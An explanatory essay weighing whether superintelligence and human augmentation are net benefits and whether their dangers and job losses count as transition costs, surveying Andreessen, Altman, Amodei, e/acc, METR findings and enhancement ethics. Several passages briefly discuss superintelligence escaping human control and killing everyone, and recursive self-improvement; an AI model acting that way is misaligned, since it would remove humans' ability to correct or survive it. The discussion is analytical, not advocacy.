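# Are superintelligence and human augmentation net benefits, and are their dangers and job losses ordinary transition costs?

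## What is being claimed, and what counts as a transition cost

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that would greatly exceed the best humans in virtually every cognitive domain. It would be better than the best physicists at physics, the best lawyers at law and the best diplomats at negotiation. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can only play chess. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its modern sense in a 2014 book. Nobody has built a superintelligence, but companies are trying. Meta set up its Superintelligence Labs in 2025, and in February of that year investors valued Safe Superintelligence, a start-up without a product, at $30 billion.

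Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work about as well as a capable human, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. An AGI could keep a firm's accounts, draft its contracts and learn an unfamiliar office job, but it might be no better at any of these than a good employee. Arguments about jobs mostly need only AGI, while arguments about extinction mostly concern superintelligence. The two are connected partly because an AGI could do AI research and so might help build its own successor, a loop that researchers call recursive self-improvement.

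Human augmentation means raising human capacities beyond the normal range through drugs, genetic selection or editing, implants, or close reliance on AI tools. One example is using genetic tests at a fertility clinic to choose the embryo with the highest predicted intelligence. A pacemaker does not count because it only restores normal heart function.

How close present systems are to AGI depends on the task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October 2026 the company's AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent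 eleven weeks inside the rival company Anthropic. It found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), with human researchers still in control, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check that figure properly. The models' judgement remains weak. When Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues had models design new tests of AI for *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Gains on tasks that a computer can check nevertheless continued exponentially, according to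 Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The commentator Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour such clear-cut tasks and so overstate what AI can do in real work.

Some technologists hold that superintelligence and augmentation are good without reservation, and that the dangers and job losses are transition costs, meaning temporary harms on the way to a great improvement. Others think at least some of these harms are of a different kind. Polls in the United States and Britain have found large majorities against developing superintelligence, and in October 2025 hundreds of public figures, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, signed a statement calling for a ban.

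### Three claims that travel together

The common sentiment that "AI will do enormous good, so we should get on with it" combines three claims: that the benefits are large, that they exceed the costs, and that none of the costs should slow development. People who accept the first often accept the other two without noticing that each needs its own argument.

A large benefit is not necessarily a net benefit. A drug, for example, can cure a terrible disease and still do more harm than good. It is less obvious that AI could be a net benefit and still be better developed more slowly, but some invented numbers show how. Suppose that development at full speed brings benefits of 100 and harms of 40, for a net benefit of 60. Now suppose that a slower pace would lose 10 of the benefits, because some patients would wait longer for a cure, but would also avoid 25 of the harms, because engineers would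 find faults before they did damage. The net benefit would then be 90 minus 15, or 75, so slowing down would be the better choice even though AI is a net benefit at either pace.

Someone could also believe that the costs are dreadful and still oppose slowing down, because they expect a rival country to press ahead and bring about the same costs anyway. So a person's view on how fast to proceed does not show whether they think the benefits outweigh the costs.

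The claim that the harms are transition costs matters because it would explain why a net benefit justifies moving fast. If the harms are temporary, limited and reparable, delay prevents little harm and postpones a lot of benefit. Otherwise, the argument for speed needs other support, such as competition with a rival country.

### Four conditions

Writers use the phrase "transition cost" loosely. In the strict sense, it implies that the transition leads to a better state, and it implies four things about the loss itself.

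A transition cost is temporary, ending soon enough to matter to the people who bear it. It is bounded, so however badly things go, the damage stays within a limit that can be roughly stated beforehand. It is recoverable, meaning that people can afterwards get back to a position at least as good as the old one, which requires that those who would rebuild are still there. It is also compensable: money or help could make the losers whole, and there is somebody to provide it and somebody to receive it.

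An event can meet some of these conditions and fail others. A fire in an archive is over in a night and destroys only what was in the building, but nobody can recover a manuscript that existed in one copy. A recession ends and economies recover from it, but nobody can say at the start how deep it will be.

A factory closure is the clearest example of what people usually mean by a transition cost. In a hypothetical case, a plant that has made car parts for two generations shuts because a newer plant elsewhere makes them more cheaply.

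The loss is bounded. It cannot exceed the wages, the trade of local shops and suppliers, the taxes and the value of the houses, and other towns carry on as before. It is recoverable because banks, schools and employers in the rest of the country are intact and can help the town find another living, though a particular town may never manage it. It is compensable because car makers and their customers now pay less for parts, and that saving could fund severance pay, pensions and retraining.

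Whether the loss is temporary depends on the worker. A young fitter moves away and finds work, but a machinist a few years from retirement, who owns a house that nobody now wants to buy, may never earn his old wage again. For him, the transition lasts for the rest of his working life, even if the economy as a whole has adjusted.

Compensation has a similar problem. When economists call a closure efficient, they usually mean that the winners could pay the losers in full and still come out ahead, not that they will. A loss that could be compensated may therefore never be, and what matters to the machinist is whether the payment is actually made.

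So the closure passes the test for the economy as a whole, passes with some doubt for the town, and fails in part for some of the people in it. After the closure, other kinds of work still exist for people to move into. One of the main points in dispute is whether that would still be true if machines could do most work.

At the other extreme, human extinction fails all four conditions, since nobody would be left to recover or to receive a payment. A person who calls AI's dangers transition costs can accept this and still argue that extinction will not happen, or that its chance is too small to weigh. Assessing a risk therefore means asking both what kind of loss it would be and how likely it is. A permanent loss is still permanent if it is unlikely, though a low probability may be a good reason to worry about it less.

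### Who holds what

In his essays, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen considers AI good without reservation and accepts all three claims. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks AI is good if its makers first make it safe. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that in an essay of 12 September 2026 he called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have long worked on the control of advanced AI, say that nobody should build superintelligence, because with anything like present methods it would kill everyone. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a normal technology that will spread over decades and require ordinary remedies.

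These positions differ on more than how hopeful they are. Amodei expects very large benefits but rejects the claim about speed. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept that a superintelligence under reliable human control would be a marvel, but they deny that anyone knows how to make one. Narayanan and Kapoor, unlike all the others, doubt the premise that anything like superintelligence is coming soon. The industry is also divided. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed Amodei's call, while Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, and President Trump disagreed with it.

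People who are worried about AI also disagree with one another. Safety researchers' warnings grew sharply more urgent in the autumn of 2026, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo now expects an "intelligence explosion", a runaway form of recursive self-improvement, in 2027. But even in that small circle, the consensus is that the most extreme risks are a few years away rather than a few months, and many of its premises are still disputed.

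### Where the arguments divide

Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to find out whether these people want different things or expect different things to happen by breaking down their arguments into parts. They used transcripts of the Lex Fridman Podcast, where AI researchers, executives and critics explain their views in interviews that typically last two to three hours. The first version of the study covered 463 transcripts, up to April 2025.

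The method treats an opinion as the conclusion of a chain of premises and sorts the premises into five types: statements of present or past fact, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions, and value judgements. "AI will do most office work within ten years" is a forecast, "new machines create more jobs than they destroy" is a claim about causes, and "a life without work is a poor one" is a value judgement. Speakers leave many premises unsaid, and the study fills these in by assuming the speaker is trying to be coherent. Two language models extracted the chains independently, and a third compared their output and settled on the final chains. The researchers set optimistic chains beside pessimistic ones on the same topic and looked for where the reasoning first diverged. The study's first version yielded 1,130 conclusions about AI's risks and effects, and an enlarged version in 2026 yielded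 1,943.

The disagreement about extinction was over whether the makers of a complex system can settle its behaviour in advance or whether it will develop properties that nobody planned. In one of the chains, the AI researcher Yann LeCun reasons that AGI will arrive gradually, that intelligence brings no desire to dominate, that designers can control how AI behaves, and that decades of small improvements will make AI safe, as they did jet engines. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy concludes that superintelligence carries overwhelming risks that nobody can adequately control.

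People disagree about whether past technologies are a guide to how AI will affect employment. Optimists say that earlier technologies destroyed many jobs but created many more. Pessimists reply that AI may create new jobs and then do them itself.

Both disputes can be stated in terms of the four conditions. LeCun's comparison of AI to jet engines amounts to an argument that AI's dangers are recoverable, since engineers can learn from a crash only if some of them survive it. The dispute over jobs is largely about whether the loss is temporary.

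Truong and colleagues also report that neither dispute involved significant disagreement over moral values. If so, evidence could in principle settle much of both disputes, and the record of past technologies is worth studying closely. The finding is tentative, however. Podcast guests are not a random sample, and about 88% of those who discussed AI risk were men. Two doctoral students checked the extraction against thirty of the model-written summaries, and in the 2026 round they accepted 196 of 200 chains without reservation. This check gives more assurance about the chains than about the summaries or the diagnosis of where two chains split.

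The doubt about values is more serious. Earlier work by Koçak and others, which the paper cites, found that language models tend to attribute disagreements to beliefs about causes too often. People also don't state aims they take for granted. Two guests can agree that prosperity is good and extinction is bad, but differ greatly over how much risk of extinction they would accept for the sake of prosperity. This difference in values may never come up in an interview where one guest puts the risk near zero and the other puts it near certainty.

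## The case that superintelligence is good without reservation

People who put the chance of an AI catastrophe near zero still need to explain why superintelligence would make life better, and why nobody should wait for it. Several technologists have written at length on both points. In their own terms, the argument goes like this:

1. Intelligence has raised human welfare. Without it we would have no science, medicine or law, and would still be scratching a living from the soil.
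2. AI will make intelligence abundant, so it will do more good than almost anything people have built before.
3. Every important technology has set off a moral panic, and the fear of AI is the latest one.
4. AI can save lives, so slowing it down costs lives.
5. Markets spread the gains, because the owner of a technology makes the most money by selling it to everybody.

They conclude that developers should build AI as fast as they can. The premises about intelligence support the claim that the benefits are large, the premise about moral panics rules out most of the costs, and the premise about delay makes a net benefit a reason to move fast. No author makes the argument in exactly this form, but Marc Andreessen comes closest.

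### Andreessen's two essays

Andreessen co-created one of the first web browsers and later co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which published his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* in June 2023. He says research shows that more intelligent people do better at school and work, live longer and are better parents. He then makes the same claim about civilisation as a whole, saying that people have used intelligence to raise living standards about 10,000-fold in 4,000 years. He gives no source for that number. Economic historians usually estimate that average income has grown tens of times, not thousands, which is still an enormous gain.

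Andreessen considers five dangers and dismisses four of them. He calls the idea that AI will decide to kill everyone a "category error", because software wants nothing. He also denies that AI will ruin society with harmful output or cause crippling inequality or mass unemployment. He blames the fear of unemployment on the mistaken belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work. He accepts the fifth danger, that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments, and proposes to counter it by enforcing existing laws and using AI for defence. His greatest fear is that China will dominate AI. Andreessen therefore has reservations, but he sees none of them as a reason to slow down, and he treats China as a reason to speed up.

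His evidence for a moral panic is that people also feared electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet. He grants that many technologies have done harm and that a panic does not prove there is nothing to worry about. This concession weakens the premise considerably, because past exaggerated fears are a reason to be suspicious of the next one, but it still needs to be examined.

Other optimists do not think the fear of AI follows the usual pattern. An essay in Arena, a magazine sympathetic to technology, complains that no other general-purpose technology entered society with such an obsession over its risks. If so, earlier panics are a poorer guide to the public reaction to AI. The essay also complains, fairly, that people who warn about AI tend to mention "curing disease" in passing and never work out what the benefits would be.

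Four months later, Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, gave a more general argument for growth, which he says can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. He argues that only technology can sustain growth indefinitely, because populations in rich countries are shrinking and natural resources are limited. He wants to put intelligence and energy into a feedback loop that makes goods almost free, and he thinks the Earth could easily support 50 billion people. He believes in augmentation as firmly as in AI, and expects intelligent machines to make people more capable and so better paid.

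In the manifesto, Andreessen also makes his bluntest claim about delay, calling it "a form of murder" because it lets people die whom AI would have saved. He writes that medicine is in the Stone Age compared with what people and machines could achieve together. A commentary in Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone seriously wants to slow AI in science and medicine, and also asked about the lives that AI could end. Andreessen can answer the first question, since the general-purpose systems that frighten people might also help to find cures, and pausing them could delay those cures. The second question is harder for him, because choosing between delay and speed requires an estimate of the deaths from each. He leaves out the deaths from haste because he thinks the number is close to zero, so his argument works only for someone who has already dismissed the danger.

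Andreessen's favourite example of how markets work is the electric car maker Tesla, which sold an expensive sports car first and used the money to develop cheaper models. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that innovators keep about 2% of the value they create and the rest goes to society. That estimate is an average for the American economy in the late twentieth century, when most adults had wages to spend. Lower prices do little for someone with no income. Andreessen replies that comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by buying some things from others, guarantees high employment at any level of technology. One of the main disputes about AI and jobs is whether comparative advantage also guarantees a decent wage.

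Andreessen's descriptions of AI are also in tension. He describes it as a computer program like any other, no more likely to come alive than a toaster, when he discusses danger, but as a "universal problem solver" and perhaps the best thing civilisation has ever made when he discusses benefits. Both descriptions could be true, since a tool could be immensely powerful and still have no aims of its own. But the more extraordinary AI is, the less anyone can learn about it from the history of earlier technologies such as the radio.

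### Acceleration as a law of nature

Andreessen has also endorsed effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement whose members want technology, especially AI, to develop without restriction. The name is a play on effective altruism, a movement whose members often worry about AI. E/acc first appeared in a 2022 newsletter by four pseudonymous authors. One of them, who called himself Beff Jezos, turned out to be Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google.

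The founders of effective accelerationism (e/acc) claim that physics supports their view. The second law of thermodynamics says that entropy tends to increase. Entropy is roughly a measure of how far energy has spread out and become useless. The physicist Jeremy England has proposed that matter with an outside source of energy tends to arrange itself so that it absorbs and dissipates more of that energy, and that life may have begun this way. The founders of e/acc take this to mean that life exists to increase entropy. Intelligent civilisations use far more energy than bacteria do, so they conclude that people should help civilisation expand and use as much energy as possible. They measure progress on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they can use, from that of a planet to that of a galaxy.

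This conclusion does not follow from the physics. Entropy will increase whether or not anyone builds AI, and a law describing what happens does not oblige anyone to speed it up. An oil fire dissipates energy very quickly, but nobody thinks that makes it good. The argument also gives humans no special place. Machines that replaced humanity and used more energy would meet its standard better than we do, which is why critics find Verdon's "post-humanism" unsettling. Andreessen, by contrast, insists that technology and markets together are "pro-human" and serve us.

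The movement's practical claim does not depend on the physics. Its members generally think that the existential risk from AI is negligible, and that if the risk were significant, many AGIs competing in a free market would contain it better than regulators could. Competition disciplines sellers whose customers can leave, but it is less clear how it would protect people from an AI system they never bought.

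The inventor Ray Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" holds that each technological advance speeds up the next. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he forecast human-level AI by 2029 and a "singularity" by 2045, when people would have merged with machines and multiplied their intelligence many times over. He kept both dates in a 2024 sequel. The 2029 forecast looks much less eccentric now than it did in 2005, but even if it proves correct, that would not show that the results will be good. His law is also really a trend. Andreessen writes that accelerationists should deliberately push technology forward to make sure the law comes true, which would be unnecessary if it were a law of nature.

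### Altman's gentle singularity

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, makes a calmer version of the case. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) wrote that the takeoff had already started and that humanity was close to building superintelligence. He expected systems that could work out new insights in 2026 and robots that could do tasks in the physical world perhaps in 2027. He expected intelligence and energy to become abundant in the 2030s, and people to still love their families and swim in lakes.

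Altman relies on several self-reinforcing loops. Recursive self-improvement might fit a decade's research into a year or even a month. The money that AI earns pays for more data centres. If people built the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, those robots could mine, transport and manufacture what is needed to build more robots and chip factories. As data centres become cheaper to build, the price of intelligence should fall towards the price of the electricity that runs it. He puts the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours, about what an oven uses in a little over a second.

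In an earlier post, *Three Observations*, Altman explained why he expects the value of AI to grow faster than its cost. He wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each equal step in intelligence costs ten times as much as the last. That would be a poor bargain on its own, but he added that the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold each year and that the value of intelligence grows "super-exponentially", meaning that each step multiplies the value by more than the previous step did. Once a step multiplies the value by more than ten, it is a better buy than the one before, and there is no obvious reason to stop investing. Altman gives price data for the fall in cost but no comparable evidence for the growth in value, on which the conclusion depends.

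He treats job losses as a transition cost. He writes that whole classes of jobs will disappear, but that the world will get richer so quickly that governments can consider policies they could never afford before, and that people will find new things to do, as they did after the Industrial Revolution. Under the four conditions, he is claiming that the loss is recoverable and compensable, but he does not say who will pay the compensation.

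Altman does have reservations. He says the best path is to solve the alignment problem first, by making sure AI systems reliably act on what people collectively want over the long term, and only then to make superintelligence cheap and widely available. His example of failure is social media feeds, which are very good at keeping people scrolling but override what those people would prefer on reflection. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, accuses him of trying to convince readers that everything will be fine when by default it will not be. The tone of Altman's essay does seem at odds with its content, because if nobody has yet solved the problem he puts first, "gentle" is more a hope than a forecast.

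### A century of biology in a decade

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei asks how much being smarter helps with a particular task, and how soon, a question that Altman mostly skips. He imagines "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks, and runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

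Amodei borrows an idea from economics. An air force needs planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots is of little use once the planes have run out. In the same way, extra intelligence helps only until something else runs short, and he lists five things that might:

- **The speed of the physical world.** Cells grow and animals age at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the result of the one before.
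- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of clever theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, and even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can now.
- **Human constraints.** These include laws, clinical trial rules and people's reluctance to change their habits.
- **The laws of physics.** No amount of intelligence will send a signal faster than light.

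Suppose, for example, that a research project takes ten years, with eight spent on thinking and planning and two on waiting for cells to grow and patients to respond. An AI that did all the thinking and planning instantly would make the project five times faster by cutting it to two years, but no further increase in intelligence would shorten it more. The project could become ten times faster only if the waiting took up no more than one of the original ten years.

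Amodei answers that AI could run many projects at once and, over time, find ways around some of the limits, for instance by replacing animal experiments with work on cells. He also argues that biology depends on intelligence more than people think. By his estimate, about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of the field's progress. The same few scientists keep making these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many of the discoveries could also have come much earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.

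He therefore guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at ten times the present rate, which would bring 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical that anyone could fit a century into a single year, because too many experiments would have to work the first time. He thinks clinical trials are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work, and detecting a small effect takes a huge study. The COVID-19 vaccines worked so well that regulators approved them in nine months.

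If Amodei is right, the benefits would be extraordinary. He expects medicine to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, prevent Alzheimer's, cure most mental illness and cut cancer by 95% or more. He thinks the human lifespan could double to about 150 years. Some of these hopes are better supported than others. Amodei notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that pace they would fall by 64% in fifty years and 87% in a hundred, so compressing a century of progress into less time would bring most of the reduction he hopes for, but not all.

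The forecast about lifespan is weaker. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75, but mostly because fewer children died, and that gain cannot be repeated. Scientists would have to slow ageing itself to raise life expectancy from 75 to 150. Amodei acknowledges this difference and points to drugs that extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%. He also notes that a trial of an anti-ageing drug could take decades unless researchers find a reliable early measure of ageing.

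Amodei says these are guesses about a world in which everything goes right and AI is already under control. The essay is therefore good support for the claim that the benefits could be very large. It does not try to show that they outweigh the risks, which he describes at the start as the only thing standing between us and this future.

### From more intelligence to better lives

History does not show that intelligence alone is enough to raise living standards. Andreessen opens his manifesto with a quotation from the writer Marian Tupy, who points out that our species is 300,000 years old, spent the first 290,000 years foraging, and saw living standards soar only from the eighteenth century. They soared because people had better institutions, more accumulated knowledge, wider markets and new sources of energy, not because people had suddenly become cleverer. Andreessen can accept this, since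 he gives markets much of the credit. But it means that the gains from AI will depend on whether these other factors improve too, which is Amodei's point about planes and pilots.

The research on individuals is also less helpful than it looks. Some of the advantages of intelligence come at other people's expense. For example, if the cleverest of five candidates gets the job, the other four do not. More importantly, these studies concern people who can use their own intelligence for their own ends. A superintelligent machine's intelligence would not be yours, so whether it made your life better would depend on what the machine did and on who, if anyone, directed it.

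AI has already produced some scientific gains. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, won its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Amodei treats it as a proof of principle but admits it is a narrow tool in a narrow field.

There is also some early evidence from medicine. In 2025 the company Insilico Medicine published a trial of rentosertib, a drug its researchers had designed with the help of AI to treat a fatal scarring of the lungs. Over twelve weeks, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost 20. This is encouraging, but the trial had only 71 patients and mainly tested safety. It also fits Amodei's account of the limits, because AI shortened the search for the drug but patients still had to take it for twelve weeks.

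Evidence on productivity is harder to interpret, because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In 2025, Altman wrote that scientists were reporting being two or three times as productive with AI. The same year, METR published a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when allowed to use AI tools, though they believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. Those tools are now well out of date, so the trial doesn't show how much AI helps programmers today, but it is still a good reason not to rely on self-reports. The gains that OpenAI and METR have measured since then are mostly in AI research, which may lead to better medicine but is not yet a benefit to patients.

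### Who still holds the view, and who profits from it

Some optimists have not changed their minds. In January 2026, a16z reissued a 2023 discussion of the manifesto, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*. Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed Amodei's call to slow down. In October, Stephen Messer, a co-founder of the AI company Collective[i], wrote in Fortune that we could be at the start of the most magical period any generation has lived through (*The death of humanity*, 2026).

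Messer's main evidence is about jobs. He writes that American unemployment stayed between 4.3% and 4.5% through 2025 and the first three quarters of 2026, and that economists at Anthropic found no detectable rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI. This evidence counts against predictions of mass unemployment by now, but it isn't evidence about the effects of machines that can do most work, which nobody has built yet.

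Some of his other evidence is weaker. He cites an estimate that AI created a net 107,200 American jobs in 2024, but by his own figures employers added 178,000 jobs in March 2026 alone. He also argues that high inflation is a sign of a strong labour market, but then lists wars, tariffs and an oil shock, which can all raise prices without creating jobs.

He also accuses the "doomers" of moving the goalposts, saying they predicted mass unemployment until about 2023 and switched to extinction when it didn't arrive. This may be true of some people, but Bostrom published his book on the dangers of superintelligence in 2014, and Yudkowsky was writing about them before that.

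Altman and Amodei have both become more cautious, though neither ever held the view without reservation. Amodei has written a companion essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, on the dangers of the same powerful AI. OpenAI backed Amodei's call for a slower pace fifteen months after Altman wrote that the takeoff was under way. Both men still believe in the benefits, but they now put more weight on the condition Altman had already put first, that developers must make AI safe before they spread it everywhere.

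Nearly all of these writers stand to make money from AI. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, and he ends his 2023 essay by saying he is thrilled to back the engineers who build AI. Altman wrote in September 2025 that more computing power was "the literal key to increasing revenue". Even a sympathetic newsletter, Faster, Please!, described him as "hardly a disinterested observer". Amodei runs a rival to Altman's company and says he avoided writing about the benefits for a long time, partly because it can sound like propaganda.

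The optimists make the same charge against their opponents. Andreessen borrows economists' distinction between the "Baptists", who sincerely wanted Prohibition, and the "bootleggers", who supported it because they profited from selling alcohol illegally. He counts paid safety researchers among the bootleggers, and warns that large AI companies could use regulation to shut out smaller competitors, much as he thinks the big banks did after the 2008 financial crisis. Messer says most people who call AI dangerous need it to be dangerous because that makes them important.

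The worry about large companies is reasonable, since a rich firm can follow expensive rules more easily than a start-up can. The charge against everyone who warns of danger is much weaker, and Messer's own evidence counts against it. Anthropic warns about AI more than most companies do, yet its economists published the finding on unemployment that he uses to reassure his readers. Andreessen concedes that impugning people's motives is not enough and that their arguments deserve an answer on the merits. His own arguments deserve the same treatment, even though he is a venture capitalist with money in AI.

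## The case for augmenting people, and the moral objections

Andreessen expects people, as well as machines, to become more capable through technology. Philosophers have debated for decades, mostly without AI in mind, whether it would be good to make healthy people cleverer, stronger or longer-lived if there were a safe way to do it. Assuming a safe method separates the moral question from the medical one, but it is a large assumption, because brain implants are still mostly experimental aids for disabled patients and embryo tests predict intelligence only weakly.

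*Human Enhancement Ethics* (2008), the introduction to a collection edited by the philosophers Julian Savulescu and Nick Bostrom, describes two camps. Transhumanists think people should be free to transform themselves quite radically, while bioconservatives think we should not substantially alter human biology. Several of the best-known writers on the subject fit neither label well.

### Augmentation that people already accept

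The simplest argument in favour is that people already augment themselves and mostly approve of it. Vaccines and schooling are better examples than the usual one, glasses, which only restore normal sight. A vaccine gives a healthy child a defence she could otherwise get only by falling ill, and a school teaches her to read, which nobody could do for most of our species' existence. Savulescu points to sport, where effective aids such as caffeine, creatine and altitude training are legal but the hormone erythropoietin is not. Altitude training and erythropoietin both raise the number of red blood cells, so the rule is hard to defend on the grounds that only one of them improves on nature.

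In his 2011 book *Beyond Humanity?*, the philosopher Allen Buchanan makes the same argument on a larger scale. He counts literacy, numeracy and science as enhancements, and thinks we should judge biomedical methods by their effects, as we do these. He adds that the gains often spread, since a person who can read is more useful to everyone else who can. He also rejects the idea that evolution has tuned us so finely that any change must do harm. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, which often differs from what makes a life go well.

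Genetic editing differs from schooling because a person can forget or reject what she was taught, but she can't undo an edit to her genes, and she may pass it on to her children. People also trust vaccines because researchers first tested them on thousands of volunteers. Nobody could test a heritable genetic change that way without creating the children who would carry it. So the continuity argument is a good answer to someone who thinks augmentation is wrong in itself, but it can't show that any particular method is safe.

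### Choosing the best child

Savulescu went further in 2001, arguing that parents who can choose among possible children should choose the one they expect, on the information available, to have the best life. He called this principle procreative beneficence. Suppose a couple at a fertility clinic has two embryos, and a test shows that one would probably develop severe asthma. Most people would pick the other. Savulescu applied the same reasoning to traits unrelated to disease, such as a good memory or a cheerful temperament, because they can also affect how well a life goes. He thought doctors could advise parents and try to persuade them, but he did not propose forcing anyone.

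Following the principle doesn't make any child better off than he would otherwise have been, because if the couple picks the first embryo, the second never becomes a child. Savulescu's reason for choosing has to be that one possible life would contain more good than the other. That reason makes sense on an impersonal view, which judges an outcome by all the lives it contains. Someone with a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who already exist or will exist whatever we decide, has much less reason to accept it.

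Sparrow (2007), in *Procreative Beneficence, Obligation, and Eugenics*, objects that Savulescu confuses reasons with obligations. A mother has some reason to send her son to the best school in the country, but she does nothing wrong by choosing a decent one nearby. Savulescu could claim only that parents have a reason to select, which other reasons may outweigh. This is more plausible but implies much less, because a couple who would rather leave things to chance may have better reasons for doing so.

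### The reversal test

People who think it would be bad to make everyone cleverer usually think it would also be bad to make everyone less clever. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, ask how both could be true. They suspect that people hold both views because of status quo bias, an irrational preference for the way things already are.

Psychologists have found this bias in many settings. In a survey that Bostrom and Ord describe, one group of Californian electricity customers had a much more reliable supply than another. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of reliability and price. Of the customers with the reliable supply, 60.2% chose to keep it and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service. Of those with the unreliable supply, 58.3% kept theirs and 5.8% chose the more reliable one. It seems more likely that people favoured what they were used to than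 that each group already had the service it liked best.

The reversal test looks for the same bias in moral judgements:

1. A critic says that raising some quantity, such as average intelligence, would be bad overall.
2. Ask the critic whether lowering it would be good.
3. If the critic says that would be bad too, they are claiming that the present level is a local optimum, meaning that a small step in either direction would make things worse.
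4. A quantity that can vary over a wide range usually has very few local optima, so it would be a coincidence if we were standing on one. The critic therefore owes an explanation.
5. If the critic has none, we should suspect status quo bias.

Some critics argue that evolution has already made human intelligence about right. Bostrom and Ord accept that the size of the human heart relative to the body is probably about right, because evolution would have weeded out worse ratios, but they don't think this reasoning works for intelligence. Bigger brains needed more food when food was scarce and made birth more dangerous, but food is now plentiful in rich countries and surgeons can perform caesareans. Our ancestors also had no need to concentrate on abstract material for hours at a time.

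A critic might instead object that the change would be disruptive. Few people doubt that the metric system is better than American units, but switching may still not be worth the trouble. If children became cleverer, schools would have to rewrite their lessons, and some games would become too easy. Bostrom and Ord reply that society would go through this disruption once but benefit permanently. Such disruptions are transition costs in the strict sense, and the critic would have to show that they are unusually large.

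Bostrom and Ord designed a second version, the double reversal test, to deal with such replies. In it, a poison that nobody can remove gets into the water supply and will cause mild brain damage in everyone. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage, and people take it. Many years later, the poison starts to disappear. If people do nothing, they will become cleverer than they have ever been.

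Almost everyone would say they should not put more poison in the water to stop that. If they leave the water alone, they end up in the same position as a society that was never poisoned and took the therapy. So if leaving the water alone is good, it seems that taking the therapy without the poison would also have been good. The story also accounts for transition costs. When the poison fades, schools have to rewrite their lessons just as they would after any other rise in intelligence, and nobody thinks avoiding that work would justify brain damage.

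This is a strong argument, but it is easy to overlook its assumption that the treatment is safe. In the story, people have already taken the therapy and it has turned out to be safe, so leaving the water alone exposes them to the effects of being cleverer but not to the risks of an untried treatment. Bostrom and Ord state from the start that they assume the method is medically safe and affordable. They also say that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range is more likely than a narrow one to contain an optimum. The test deals only with consequences, so it can't settle whether parents have the right to design a child.

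Clarke (2016) argues that critics can meet the burden of proof in a way Bostrom and Ord missed, and that the test is useful in fewer cases than they think. In one defence of the status quo, the philosopher G. A. Cohen held that we can reasonably cherish an existing valuable thing even if we could replace it with something slightly better. It is easier to feel this way about an old friend than about the average score on an intelligence test.

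### When everyone is ten centimetres taller

A positional good is valuable to you only because you have more of it than other people do. Height is partly positional. Suppose that three people are 160, 170 and 180 cm tall, and that tall people have an advantage in getting jobs. If a drug adds 10 cm to each of them, their order and the gaps between them stay the same, so nobody gains an advantage. But they all need bigger clothes, and the tallest has to duck under more doorways.

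People might buy the drug anyway. Suppose two candidates are competing for a job worth $100,000, which will go to the taller one. They are the same height, so each has an even chance. The drug costs $10,000. If neither buys it, each can expect $50,000 on average. If only one does, she gets $90,000 after paying for the drug and the other gets nothing. If both buy it, their chances are even again and each can expect $40,000. Each is better off buying whatever the other does, so both buy it and end up $10,000 poorer than if neither had. In this case a free market would produce the wrong result even though everyone chose freely and the drug was perfectly safe.

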